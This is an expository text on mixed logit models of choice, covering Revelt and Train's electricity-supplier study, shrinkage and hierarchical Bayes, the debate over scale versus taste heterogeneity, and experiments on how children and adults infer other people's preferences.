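- **Price.** A supplier charged a fixed price per kilowatt-hour, a time-of-day rate (11 cents from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and 5 cents at night) or a seasonal rate (10 cents in summer, 8 in winter and 6 in spring and fall).
- **Contract length.** During the contract the supplier had to keep to its stated price, and the customer had to pay a penalty for leaving.
- **Company.** The supplier was the local utility, another well-known company or an unfamiliar one.

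Revelt and Train fitted mixed logits by simulated likelihood, as in the car study, but held out each customer's last choice to test the models' predictions. They tried four sets of mixing distributions. The best-fitting model had normal distributions for contract length and the two company features, and lognormal distributions for the time-of-day and seasonal rates. The figures below come from that model unless stated otherwise.

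The model gives every customer the same price coefficient, −0.88 for each cent per kilowatt-hour. Dividing a feature's coefficient by 0.88 gives a customer's willingness to pay for it, the price increase they would accept in return. The average customer would pay 0.24 cents more per kilowatt-hour for a contract one year shorter, and 2.5 cents more for the local utility than for an unfamiliar company.

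Customers' tastes vary a good deal around these averages. The estimated distribution implies that about 29% prefer a longer contract, perhaps because it protects them from price rises. About 10% would rather buy from an unfamiliar company than from their local utility. Revelt and Train point out that only 1% of California's residential customers had left their local utility after two years of open competition.

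The time-of-day results are harder to interpret. Somebody who uses three-quarters of their electricity during the day would pay 9.5 cents on average, and the median customer in the model treats the plan like a fixed price of about 9.6 cents. But nobody can pay more than 11 cents or less than 5 under this plan. In the estimated distribution, 37% of customers treat the plan as if it cost more than 11 cents, and 6% as if it cost less than 5. Either the coefficient includes something besides price, such as the inconvenience of keeping track of the time, or the lognormal distribution has the wrong shape.

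### The population as a prior

To move from the population to one customer, imagine offering that customer's menus to everybody. The mixing distribution g(β) gives the share of people with tastes β. Of those people, a fraction P(y | β) would make exactly the same sequence of choices y as the customer did, where P(y | β) is the product of the logit probabilities of the separate choices. Adding up over all possible tastes gives P(y), the share of the whole population that would choose this way. Among the people who would choose this way, tastes therefore have the distribution

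h(β | y) = P(y | β) · g(β) / P(y)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the mixing distribution as the prior. Revelt and Train call h the conditional distribution of tastes. A computer approximates h by drawing many sets of tastes from the mixing distribution and weighting each set by the probability of the customer's choices given those tastes.

The same reasoning predicts the next choice. The probability that the customer now picks option i is the share of the population that would make the choices y followed by i, divided by the share that would make the choices y:

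P(i | y) = P(y, then i) / P(y)

Suppose that half of all customers choose green power 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. One customer chooses green three times in four. The probability of that record is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 for the first type and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 for the second. The first is 16 times as large and the types are equally common, so the chance that the customer is of the first type is 16/17, or about 94%. The chance of a green choice next time is then

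(16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2 = 13/17

or about 76%.

Bayes' rule also provides a check on the model. If the population distribution is right, averaging all the customers' conditional distributions should reproduce it. Revelt and Train found a close match when they treated their population estimates as exact. When they allowed for sampling error, they found a mismatch for the time-of-day and seasonal rates in the three models that fitted less well, and the individual estimates in those models moved toward the values in the lognormal model. They took this as a sign that the three models assumed distributions of the wrong shape, but they could not explain why the mismatch appeared only when they allowed for sampling error.

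### Shrinkage

If the customer had chosen green four times out of four, the two-type model would put the probability of green next time at just under 80%, not 100%. This pull toward what is common in the population is called shrinkage. It helps keep the analyst from reading too much into a few choices.

How far the estimate moves, and even in which direction, depends on the assumed population. The customer with three green choices in four has a personal average of 75%, and the two-type model raises it to 76% because it contains nobody whose true rate is 75%. Now replace the two types with a smooth spread of customers (a beta distribution) that has the same mean of 50% and the same standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The prediction after n choices is then a weighted average:

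prediction = w × (the customer's own share) + (1 − w) × 50%, where w = n / (n + 1.78)

With four choices, w is 0.69 and the prediction is 67%. With nine green choices in twelve, w is 0.87 and the prediction is 72%. Past choices are less useful for prediction when customers differ less. If the standard deviation were only 10 points, w would be 0.14 after four choices and the prediction would be 54%.

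Revelt and Train measured the effect on simulated customers whose true tastes they knew. Two coefficients varied, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Choices observed per customer | Average error of the estimated taste | Standard deviation of the estimates across customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

The first ten choices provide most of the information about a person's tastes. Marco Hoogerbrugge and Kees van der Wagt found similarly that predictions for individuals in real surveys stopped improving after about the tenth question, according to 2006 conference proceedings from Sawtooth Software, a maker of survey software. The last column of the table also shows that individual estimates vary less than true tastes do. An analyst who treats the distribution of these estimates as the distribution of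 tastes will therefore underestimate how much people differ.

Shrinkage can also hide unusual people. A normal prior puts very few people far from the mean, so it pulls the estimate of an extreme customer's tastes strongly toward the centre. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, warn that overcoming a normal prior may take a very large amount of data per person when true tastes are far from normally distributed.

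### Hierarchical Bayes

Revelt and Train worked in two stages, first estimating the population by maximum likelihood and then applying Bayes' rule to each customer. Hierarchical Bayes estimates both levels together. The analyst starts with a weak prior for the population's mean and covariances, and the computer then alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current values for the population, draw a set of tastes for each person from that person's conditional distribution.
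2. Given everybody's current tastes, draw new values for the population's mean and covariances.

After many rounds the draws settle into a stable pattern, and the analyst discards the early ones. The average of one person's remaining draws estimates that person's tastes, and the spread of those draws shows how uncertain the estimate is, including the uncertainty about the population. Sawtooth Software describes the method as "borrowing" information from other individuals, which makes it possible to estimate the tastes of someone who has answered fewer questions than the model has coefficients.

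Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, concluded that classical and Bayesian methods give virtually equivalent estimates for individual customers. A replication study, *Differences Between Classical and Bayesian Estimates for Mixed Logit Models* (2017), pointed out that the belief in this similarity rested mainly on a single data set. In theory, the two kinds of estimates converge as the sample grows, under fairly mild conditions, so a large disagreement is a reason to look for a problem in the model or the computation.

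### Three customers, and a forecast

Revelt and Train reported the estimated tastes of the first three customers in their file. The table shows these estimates divided by the price coefficient, which puts them in cents per kilowatt-hour. The last two rows give the fixed price that each customer treats as equivalent to each plan.

| | Population average | Spread (standard deviation) | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 |
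|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one more year of contract | −0.24 | 0.44 | +0.22 | −0.24 | −0.45 |
| Value of the local utility over an unfamiliar company | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Value of a well-known company over an unfamiliar one | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Time-of-day rate | 10.4 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Seasonal rate | 10.2 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 12.6 | 12.3 |

Customer 1 likes long contracts and variable rates, so the local utility could keep him and charge him more. Customer 3 dislikes both and has little attachment to the local utility, which makes him a good target for a well-known company offering a fixed price without a contract. Customer 2 likes the local utility about as much as any well-known company, and Revelt and Train expect the lowest fixed price to win him.

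The researchers tested these estimates of each customer's tastes on choices they had held back. Random guessing among four suppliers gives the chosen one a probability of 25%. The mixed logit gave it an average of 35% when it treated each customer as a random member of the population, and 50% when it used the customer's earlier choices. Using the earlier choices raised the probability for 260 of the 361 customers, by an average of 26 percentage points, and lowered it for the other 101, by an average of 12 points.

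Revelt and Train suggest several reasons for the failures. The survey's designers had made the questions as different as possible, so the last one may have involved a trade-off that the customer had not faced before. The model also left out features that did not matter to customers in general but may have mattered to a few. Some people may have answered inconsistently, and some predictions would get worse by chance alone.

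A simpler calculation, which treats each customer's average estimated taste as the truth and ignores the uncertainty around it, raised the average probability assigned to the chosen supplier further, from 50% to 55%. This is weak evidence for ignoring uncertainty, because overconfident forecasts can score higher on this measure than correct ones. If a customer chooses between two suppliers and picks one of them 70% of the time, a forecaster who always gives that supplier 100% scores 0.70 on average, while one who gives the correct probabilities of 70% and 30% scores 0.58.

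### Erratic or indifferent?

A July 2026 summary in Sawtooth Software's *Hierarchical Bayes estimation* notes that shrinkage pulls the estimates for people with inconsistent choices toward the population average, as it does for people with few choices. But a customer's choices may be inconsistent because they have strong preferences and answer carelessly, or because they answer carefully but don't care much about the differences between suppliers.

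An analyst cannot separate a person's scale from their tastes using choices alone, because the coefficients estimated for person n are the product of the two, βₙ = σₙαₙ.

Suppose Ann's estimated coefficients are 2 for the local utility and −1 for each cent of price. Ben has the same tastes but twice as much noise, so his estimated coefficients are 1 and −0.5. Carl has the same amount of noise as Ann but cares half as much about the supplier and the price, which also gives coefficients of 1 and −0.5. If the local utility costs one cent more than an unfamiliar company, Ann chooses it 73% of the time, and Ben and Carl each choose it 62% of the time. Asking Ben and Carl more questions would not distinguish them, because their choice probabilities are the same on every menu.

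### The dispute over scale

From 1999 on, Jordan Louviere of the University of Technology, Sydney, and several co-authors argued that choice modellers were mistaking noise for taste. Where surveys had enough questions, his group fitted a separate model to each person. They found that tastes were generally far from normally distributed, and that one person's coefficients often looked like another's multiplied by a constant. They concluded that much of what mixed logits report as differences in taste is actually differences in how consistently people choose. Louviere and Thomas Eagle wrote a 2006 conference paper on the subject, "Confound it! That pesky little scale constant messes up our convenient assumptions".

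Fiebig and colleagues, Louviere among them, built this idea into the generalized multinomial logit, which they published in a journal in 2010. In its simpler version a person's coefficients are

βₙ = σₙ(β + ηₙ)

where β is the average taste, ηₙ is the person's own deviation from it, and σₙ is a lognormal factor that multiplies all the coefficients together. A model in which only σₙ varies is very economical. With ten features, it needs one number to describe the variation, while a normal distribution with all its correlations needs 55.

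They compared models on ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. A model with the scale factor beat the normal mixed logit on all ten, by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. It better described both people who decide almost entirely on one feature and people whose choices look random. Scale seemed to matter most for medical decisions and phones, and they tentatively suggested that complicated options make some people's choices noisier.

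Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, replied that these results do not separate scale from taste. Multiplying normal tastes by a lognormal factor produces a distribution that is no longer normal, and its different shape may entirely explain the better fit. Fiebig and colleagues had acknowledged that variation in scale is observationally equivalent to all the coefficients rising and falling together.

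Hess and Rose tested their argument on a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. With normally distributed coefficients, adding a scale factor improved the log-likelihood by about 300, which looks like strong evidence that people differ in how consistently they choose. They then switched to lognormal coefficients. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the scale factor could no longer change the shape of each coefficient's distribution and could only make the coefficients correlated.

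| Lognormal model of the Danish choices | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Uncorrelated coefficients, no scale factor | −9,462.84 |
| Uncorrelated coefficients, scale factor | −9,326.45 |
| Correlated coefficients, no scale factor | −9,326.70 |
| Correlated coefficients, scale factor | −9,323.86 |

Adding a scale factor to the first model improved the fit by 136. Allowing the time and cost coefficients to be correlated, without a scale factor, improved it by the same amount. The last three models are mathematically equivalent, and Hess and Rose attribute the small differences between them to simulation error.

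Coefficients can be correlated for many reasons. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, give the example of households buying efficient appliances. Households that respond to rebates may also respond to cheap loans, which makes the two coefficients positively correlated. Households that dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation, and differences in scale raise it. An analyst who estimates a correlation of 0.3 sees only the net result and cannot tell how much each of the three causes contributed. The usual generalized logit has a single parameter for correlation, so that parameter captures correlation from any source.

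Hess and his co-authors are right about identification. A better fit shows at most that the new distribution describes the product of scale and taste better. Much of the work by Fiebig and colleagues still holds, because their ten surveys give good reason to doubt the normal distribution. Hess and Train recommend a mixed logit that lets all the coefficients vary and be correlated, which allows for differences in scale but does not measure them separately. The Choice Modelling Academy (2025) now teaches the same point in its course on mixed logit.

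Separating taste from noise requires information from outside the choices. Hess and Rose suggest relating scale to measured characteristics of the person or the question, or adding a separate measure of how engaged people were with the survey. The analyst still has to assume that this information is related to noise and not to taste. That assumption may be wrong, because people who rush through a survey about electricity may be careless, or they may not mind which supplier they get.

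### Comparing people in money

Ann, Ben and Carl have different coefficients, but each would pay 2 cents more per kilowatt-hour for the local utility, because scale cancels when the local-utility coefficient is divided by the price coefficient. An analyst can therefore compare people's willingness to pay without knowing how noisy each person's choices are.

The model still has to let the price coefficient vary. Hess and Rose note that giving everybody the same value for any coefficient assumes that everybody has the same scale, and Revelt and Train gave everybody the same price coefficient. Suppose an analyst gives Ben a price coefficient of −1, which is right for Ann. If the local utility costs one cent more and Ben chooses it 62% of the time, the analyst infers that he values having the local utility at 1.5 cents. If it costs three cents more, he chooses it 38% of the time, and the analyst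 infers 2.5 cents. The true value is 2 cents in both cases. The estimates in the table of three customers may have the same kind of error, since some of the 361 customers were probably more careful than others.

Revelt and Train had practical reasons for giving all customers the same price coefficient. Mixed logits tend to be unstable when every coefficient varies, and it is hard to find a suitable distribution for a varying price coefficient. A normal distribution overlaps zero, which leaves the average willingness to pay undefined, and a lognormal distribution allows values very close to zero, which imply that some customers would pay implausibly large amounts.

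One way around this is to write the model in terms of willingness to pay from the start:

Uᵢ = λₙ(wₙ·xᵢ − priceᵢ) + εᵢ

Here wₙ lists what person n would pay for each feature, and λₙ is the size of the person's price coefficient. The analyst chooses a distribution for wₙ directly, so no division is needed. Scale is still part of λₙ, and Hess and Train correct the common belief that this approach removes it from the model.

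The cancellation holds for each person, but an estimate can still be wrong if the model of the population is bad. On the Danish data, a plain logit gave a value of 38 kroner for an hour's travel. A model in which people differed only in scale fitted far better but gave a value of less than 9 kroner.

Money is also an imperfect measure of how much people care. A customer with a high income may pay 3 cents more for something that matters little to him, while a poorer customer may refuse to pay 1 cent more for something that matters a great deal to her. When the options have no price, as when people compare two answers written by an AI system, the analyst has to find another common unit or make an assumption about each person's scale.

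## Children working out what a puppet likes

Children learn what other people like from an early age, usually by seeing them make only a few choices. In 2008 Lucas and colleagues proposed that young children infer these preferences much as an economist using a mixed logit model would. In *The Child as Econometrician* (2014), Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues extended the proposal to toddlers who are only beginning to understand that tastes differ.

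Here the mixed logit describes what a child assumes about someone else's choices, whereas in the car and electricity studies it described the people who were choosing. The child is assumed to believe that the person attaches a utility to each feature of an option, usually takes an option with a high utility, and keeps the same tastes from one choice to the next. The mixing distribution serves as the child's prior over those tastes, and the model uses Bayes' rule to update it from the choices the child sees.

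### Five red discs

The main evidence comes from *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010). Three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet named Squirrel look into a box of 38 toys and take out five red discs. For one group, the box held only red discs. For another, half the toys were red discs and half were blue plastic flowers, and for the third, 18% were red discs. The experimenter then put a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder in front of the child and asked for the one that Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys. On average, 0.96 of a child's two choices matched the toy Squirrel had taken when the box held only that toy, 1.29 when it made up half the box, and 1.67 when it made up 18%.

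Squirrel behaved the same way every time, so the children must have taken account of what he left in the box. If he were indifferent and picked toys at random, he would take five discs in a row with probability 1 from the first box, 0.5⁵ = 0.031 from the second and (7/38)⁵ = 0.0002 from the third. If a disc's utility to him is 3 higher than a flower's, the logit gives probabilities of 1, 0.78 and 0.37 for the three boxes. Taking five discs from the first box is therefore no evidence that he likes them. Taking five from the second is 25 times as likely if he likes discs as if he is indifferent, and taking five from the third is about 1,700 times as likely.

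The full model covers every strength of liking and disliking. Lucas and colleagues gave each kind of toy its own single feature and gave Squirrel a taste coefficient for each feature. Each coefficient has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance σ². They updated this prior by weighting a million random draws, the method used in the electricity study. They assumed that a child offers each toy with the probability that Squirrel would choose it. The third column of the table follows from these assumptions with σ² set to 2, the value they used.

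| Discs in the box | Chance that an indifferent Squirrel takes five | Model's chance that a child offers a disc | Children who offered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 33% | 48% |
| 50% | 0.031 | 63% | 65% |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 72% | 84% |

Over all three toys and all three boxes, the correlation between the model's predictions and the children's offers is 0.93. This is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only nine numbers to predict, and any rule that makes discs more popular as they become rarer would correlate well with the children's offers. The fit is more convincing because the researchers had little room to adjust the model, whose only free parameter is σ², and any value above 1 fits about equally well.

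The model fits least well in the first row. Squirrel could take only discs, so his choices give no information about his preferences under the model, which predicts that children will pick one of the three toys at random. The children offered him the disc about half the time. The difference from chance is not statistically significant, but Lucas and colleagues suggest that it arose because Squirrel was free to leave the box alone, so taking discs showed that he preferred them to something the child could not see. When they added one unseen option to each of his choices in the model, the correlation rose to 0.95 and the sum of squared errors fell from 0.076 to 0.05.

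The same issue arose with the commuter whose car was at the garage, but here the child has to guess which options were available. One test of the repair would be to show children that Squirrel had to take something. Lucas and colleagues predicted that children would then no longer prefer to offer him the disc, but they did not run this test.

Younger children respond to the contents of the box too. Balakrishnan (2012), in *Five-Year-Old Children Integrate Jointly Across Probabilistic and Social Domains When Inferring Preferences*, describes a second experiment by Kushnir's team in which 20-month-olds watched a live person instead of a puppet. The children inferred that she preferred the toys she took when those toys made up 18% of the box, but not when they made up 82%. Wellman, Kushnir and colleagues (2016) measured how long infants looked at events and report, in *Infants Use Statistical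 Sampling to Understand the Psychological World*, that even 10-month-olds attend to such statistics when they watch people.

### Detecting a preference or measuring it

Kushnir and colleagues explain their result without a choice model, proposing that children notice that the toys are not a random sample from the box and conclude that Squirrel prefers the kind he took. In its simplest form, this explanation covers only whether he has a preference, while a mixed logit also represents how strong it is.

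In *Preschoolers' Understanding of Graded Preferences*, Hu, Lucas and colleagues (2015) tested whether children understand that preferences vary in strength. In their first experiment, 31 preschoolers watched a puppet named Duckie choose between two toys at a time. He chose toy A over toy C five times out of five and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. He never chose between A and B. When asked which of those two he liked more, 25 of the 31 children (81%) said A, although they had seen him choose B more often. The children also judged whether he would prefer each toy to a new one, D, and 77% picked A over D, 61% picked B over D and 39% picked C over D.

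*The Child as Econometrician* reported the experiment before its publication and gave different percentages, with 86% for A over B and 82%, 57% and 36% for the comparisons with D. All four percentages fit whole numbers of children out of 28, not the 31 that the paper mentions, so they may come from an incomplete sample. A figure caption in that paper also swaps the choice records of A and B. The pattern of results is the same in both versions.

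Children could get the right answer in this experiment by favouring whatever Duckie always chose, so in a second experiment with 35 children, he chose A over C only five times out of six and B over C seven times out of eleven. In that experiment, 69% of the children said he liked A more than B. Hu and colleagues could not rule out that children count how often Duckie rejects each toy. He rejected A least often and C most often in both experiments, so counting rejections gives the same ranking as the mixed logit.

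The results do not rule out Kushnir's explanation either, if children can be more or less surprised. By chance alone, Duckie would choose A five times out of five about 3% of the time, and B at least seven times out of ten about 17% of the time. In the second experiment, the corresponding figures are 11% and 27%. In both experiments, the toy he chose more consistently was therefore also the one whose record was less likely to arise by chance, so a child who merely ranks the toys by how non-random his choices look will pick A both times.

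Lucas and colleagues had described a better test in 2008, in which children see a weak preference backed by many more choices. If Duckie chose B over C 40 times out of 60, the probability of B being chosen at least that often by chance would be about 0.7%, so B's result would be less likely by chance than A's five out of five. The mixed logit would still rank A higher, because 40 out of 60 is strong evidence of a mild preference. Few four-year-olds would sit through 60 choices, which may be why Hu's team used a much smaller number.

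### Why the number of flowers matters

Amos Tversky's *Elimination by aspects* (1972) proposes another theory of how people choose. Under this theory, people pick a feature, with more important features more likely to come first, and discard every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option remains. Lucas and colleagues replaced the logit with this rule and found that a straightforward version could not explain many of the basic findings.

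Squirrel's box shows one way the rule can fail. Suppose the toys' only features are being a disc and being a flower. Under the rule, Squirrel settles on one feature, discards the toys without it, and takes any toy that remains. His chance of ending up with a disc depends only on how much he cares about discs and flowers, not on whether the box holds 19 flowers or 31, so the rule predicts that children will learn the same from both boxes. But children offered him the disc more often after seeing the box with more flowers.

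The logit treats each of the 31 flowers as a separate option, just as it did the red and blue buses. That makes more sense for a puppet reaching into a box than for an adult who carefully chooses a dark chocolate from a box of mostly milk chocolates. The adult is choosing between kinds, so the number of milk chocolates is little evidence of how much she likes dark ones. The children's answers suggest that they thought Squirrel's choices were partly haphazard.

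Lucas's team also tried a version of Tversky's rule with many hidden features and preferences. If each toy has small attractions of its own, the number of toys can matter again. This version reproduced the main findings but, despite being more complicated, fitted the data less well than the mixed logit.

### Toys that nobody can see

Fawcett and Markson (2010), in *Children reason about shared preferences*, asked whether two-year-olds can use a person's tastes to judge an object they have not seen. In each of four rounds, two actors each brought out an object from the same category, such as toys. Each actor liked her own object and disliked the other's. The researchers had given one of them the more interesting objects, so her tastes usually matched the child's. Each actor then looked into a closed container and said it held either her favourite toy or one she disliked. In a control condition,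 neither actor looked inside. The child could then choose one of the hidden toys.

When both actors had praised their hidden toys, children chose the one praised by the actor who shared their tastes. They did the same when the hidden objects were books, but not when the training and test categories were very different, such as food and television shows.

Lucas and colleagues modelled this by using the mixed logit twice. The child infers each actor's tastes from the four rounds, then uses those tastes to infer what the hidden object is like. If an actor seems to like bright, noisy toys, her favourite toy is probably both, and a child who likes bright, noisy things will want it. If the container holds a book, the actor's taste for bright things may still apply, but her taste for noise probably doesn't. In the model, objects have up to twelve features, each present or absent, and only some features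 occur in more than one category. "My favourite" means the object has the highest possible utility in its category, and "I don't like it" means its utility is below zero.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the children's choices, which fell only to 0.85 when the model had 30 features. Simpler explanations account for the choices less well. Children did not choose one actor's container after she said she disliked what was in it, as they would have if they had only associated her with good toys. It also mattered whether the new category resembled the old one, which it should not have if they trusted her judgement in general.

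Children's choices were more extreme than the model predicted, especially among those who had sometimes played with the other actor's toys. This is probably because the first actor's toys appealed to almost everyone, while the prior assumes that people are on average neutral about every feature. A prior with a different mean could have allowed for this, but it would have added another free parameter. The experiment is good evidence that children generalise from tastes to features. It is weaker evidence about the logit, because the prediction depends as much on the list of features and the meaning of "favourite" as on the formula for choice.

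### One taste for everybody, or one each

A child can use the choices of others in this way only after realising that tastes differ. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested when this happens. Each child tasted raw broccoli and goldfish crackers, and 93% preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both, showed delight at one and disgust at the other, held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked for some. When she had shown delight at the broccoli, 87% of the 14-month-olds who responded still gave her crackers, while 69% of the 18-month-olds gave her broccoli.

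The evidence from the younger group is weak. Of the 81 children aged 14 months, 55 gave the experimenter nothing, and only eight responded in the broccoli condition. In the older group, results varied with age. Children just under about 18 months and one week gave her the right food half the time, the rate expected by chance, while those above that age did so 92% of the time.

Lucas and colleagues explain the change as a rational response to growing evidence. They compare a one-taste model, in which everyone has the same taste coefficients, as in a plain logit, with a many-taste model, in which each person has separate coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. Members of a toddler's family tend to like similar things, so at first the one-taste model explains their choices well enough.

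A small calculation shows how choices can favor one model over the other. Suppose a child takes crackers four times out of five and her mother takes them three times out of five. In the one-taste model, both have the same unknown rate of taking crackers. In the many-taste model, each has her own rate. Both models treat all rates as equally plausible before any choices are observed.

| Choices observed of each person | Probability of the one-taste model |
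|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 50 | 30% |
| 100 | 5% |

The many-taste model starts at a disadvantage because it can fit almost anything. It gives some of its probability to pairs with very different tastes, such as a child who always takes crackers and a mother who never does, which leaves less for a family whose tastes are similar. Statisticians call this penalty the Bayesian Occam's razor. After about 50 choices, the small difference between mother and daughter is too regular to be noise.

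The two models lead to different predictions about a stranger who has just chosen broccoli. In the one-taste model, her choice is one exception among many remembered choices of crackers, most of them the child's own, so the stranger will probably want crackers next time. In the many-taste model, the child learns nothing about the stranger from other people's choices, and the stranger's one choice suggests that she likes broccoli.

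The researchers simulated this process for a child who observes her own choices, a parent's and a sibling's, with ten times as many of her own as of either relative's. The simulated child moved from offering crackers to offering broccoli. But when the two models had equal prior probability, she first became more likely to offer crackers, much as the one-taste model gains probability in the top rows of the table. Repacholi and Gopnik's data show no such rise. Giving the one-taste model a prior probability of 90% brought the predictions closer to the data, but the researchers chose this figure knowing the results and selected the simulated family's tastes by hand. The simulation therefore shows only that more evidence could produce the shift.

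Two later experiments give more direct support. In a 2011 study that Lucas and colleagues discuss, Ma and Xu tested 16-month-olds, who should be in the middle of the change. The infants watched somebody pick a boring object six times. When she had passed over exciting objects that outnumbered the boring ones, the infants later offered her a boring toy 44% of the time. When only boring objects had been available, they did so 9% of the time. The infants were much more likely to offer the boring toy when her choices gave stronger evidence of an unusual taste, although even then most offered the exciting one.

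Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, tried to use training to bring the change about earlier. They gave the broccoli task to 55 infants aged 14 to 17 months, and 15 passed, which repeats the finding that children this young do worse than chance. The 40 who failed then watched two experimenters react to toys and foods. Half saw the experimenters like different toys, and half saw them like the same ones. Immediately afterwards, 7 of 20 infants in each group passed a test. The next day, 15 of 20 passed in the group that had seen the experimenters like different toys, compared with 7 of 20 in the other group.

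In a follow-up, the experimenter on the second day liked the same food as the infant, and 13 of 20 infants gave it to her. This makes it unlikely that the training had only taught them to hand over whatever they did not want. It is less clear why infants improved only on the second day. Doan's team had predicted an improvement on both days, and suggests that infants needed one more example or a night's sleep. The team also warns that the samples were small.

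The two models leave out the case economists consider normal, in which tastes differ between people but cluster around a shared average. Older toddlers seem to have some grasp of this. Doan, Friedman and Denison (2021), in *Toddlers and Preschoolers Understand That Some Preferences Are More Subjective Than Others*, found that two- and three-year-olds expected other people to share their food preferences more often than their colour preferences. In the model's terms, they assumed a narrow mixing distribution for food and a wide one for colours. Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues (2015), in *When Choices Are Not Personal*, found that children extended a preference to an altogether different kind of character only when two demonstrators had both taken toys that were rare in the box.

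Psychologists also disagree about what a toddler who hands over the broccoli has understood. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) describe the view that children under four do not conceive of desires as subjective and have only a sophisticated notion of what is objectively desirable. Such a child might think that broccoli is the right food for this woman without attributing any inner state to her. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) likewise find that the evidence on early understanding of preferences conflicts. The mixed logit cannot distinguish these interpretations, because it predicts the same offers whether a utility stands for a feeling or for a fact about what suits someone.

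### The same answers from different calculations

A close match between the model and the children's answers does not show that children compute a logit. Lucas and colleagues claim only that whatever children do gives a good solution to the problem, and they don't commit to a particular procedure. A child who compares the share of discs in Squirrel's hand with the share in the box would also offer discs more often as discs became rarer in the box, without any notion of utility.

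Part of the fit comes from how the model turns beliefs into offers. After watching Squirrel take five discs from a mixed box, a child who always gave him the toy he most probably liked would offer the disc every time. The model predicts 63% and 72% only because it assumes that children offer each toy with the probability that Squirrel would choose it. *Rational variability in children's causal inferences* provides some independent evidence of such matching. Four- and five-year-olds guessed the colour of a block that had fallen unseen into a machine, and they guessed each colour in proportion to its share of the mix. Perhaps a child in Kushnir's experiment imagines one plausible set of tastes for Squirrel and acts on it. That takes far less computation than averaging over a million sets, but would give the same results for a group.

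Group results also hide differences between children, just as an even split between car and bus could hide two groups of commuters with opposite preferences. Hu and colleagues checked whether each child's three comparisons with the new toy were consistent with liking A most and C least. Half of the eight possible answer patterns fit that ranking. In the first experiment, 20 of the 31 children gave one of those patterns, which is not reliably better than chance. In the second experiment, 26 of 35 did, which is reliably better than chance.

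## Adults judging what other people's choices reveal

A child who counts rejections, or who notices that a choice is unlikely to be random, will often give the same answer as a child who infers utilities. Telling these explanations apart takes more questions than a four-year-old will answer, and the child studies that Lucas and colleagues modelled in 2014 covered only 11 different choices. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested adults on 47 different choices in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*.

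### Rules of thumb and inverse decision-making

Suppose Alice orders the only boxed lunch that contains an eggplant sandwich. She probably likes eggplant. But if hers is also the only box with a cookie, she may have ordered it for the cookie.

Social psychologists have usually explained such judgements with rules that link the surface features of a choice directly to a preference. In 1965 Jones and Davis proposed that a choice is most informative about attractions unique to the chosen option. Newtson (1974) tested two versions of this rule. Under these, an observer can be surer that somebody wanted a particular thing if the chosen option has few other attractions, or if the rejected options have many.

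The rules are sensible, but nobody has a complete list of them, and they don't settle what to conclude when two of them conflict. In inverse decision-making, the observer instead assumes a model of how preferences lead to choices, here a logit, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the preferences from the choice. Jern and colleagues add up the utilities of the items in an option to get the option's utility, so a bag with two candies is worth the sum of the two.

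In their smallest example, someone chooses among three bags, which hold candy A, candy B and candy X respectively, and takes X. Each candy has a utility of either 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The posterior comes from multiplying each prior probability by the logit probability of choosing X and dividing by the total, which is 1/3.

| Utilities of A and B | Utility of X | Prior | Chance of choosing X | Posterior |
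|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.333 | 0.216 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 0.144 | 0.576 | 0.249 |
| One of each | 1 | 0.288 | 0.212 | 0.183 |
| One of each | 2 | 0.192 | 0.422 | 0.243 |
| Both 2 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.155 | 0.045 |
| Both 2 | 2 | 0.064 | 0.333 | 0.064 |

The probability that X has a utility of 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.556, so X's expected utility rises from 1.40 to 1 × 0.444 + 2 × 0.556 = 1.56.

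### Why the likelihood is not enough

An observer could judge how much somebody likes X by its expected utility, or by the probability that X is the person's favourite, ties included. In the example, that probability is 0.616 before the observer sees any choice. After seeing one, the observer updates the probability with Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the chance of the observed choice if X is the favourite (the likelihood) and dividing by the overall chance of the choice, averaged over the tastes the person might have. This average is the mixed logit probability from earlier sections, with the observer's prior as the mixing distribution.

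| Choice | Expected utility of X | Probability that X is the favourite | Chance of the choice if X is the favourite | Overall chance of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and X together, over B and X together | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and X together, over B | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| X over A | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| X over A and B | 1.56 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Intuitively, taking X over both A and B shows a stronger liking for X than taking it over A alone. An observer who used only the likelihood would conclude the opposite, because the likelihood is higher with one alternative (0.59) than with two (0.42). A person whose favourite is X is less likely to take it when there are two alternatives, but everyone else is even less likely to, and only the overall probability of the choice accounts for this.

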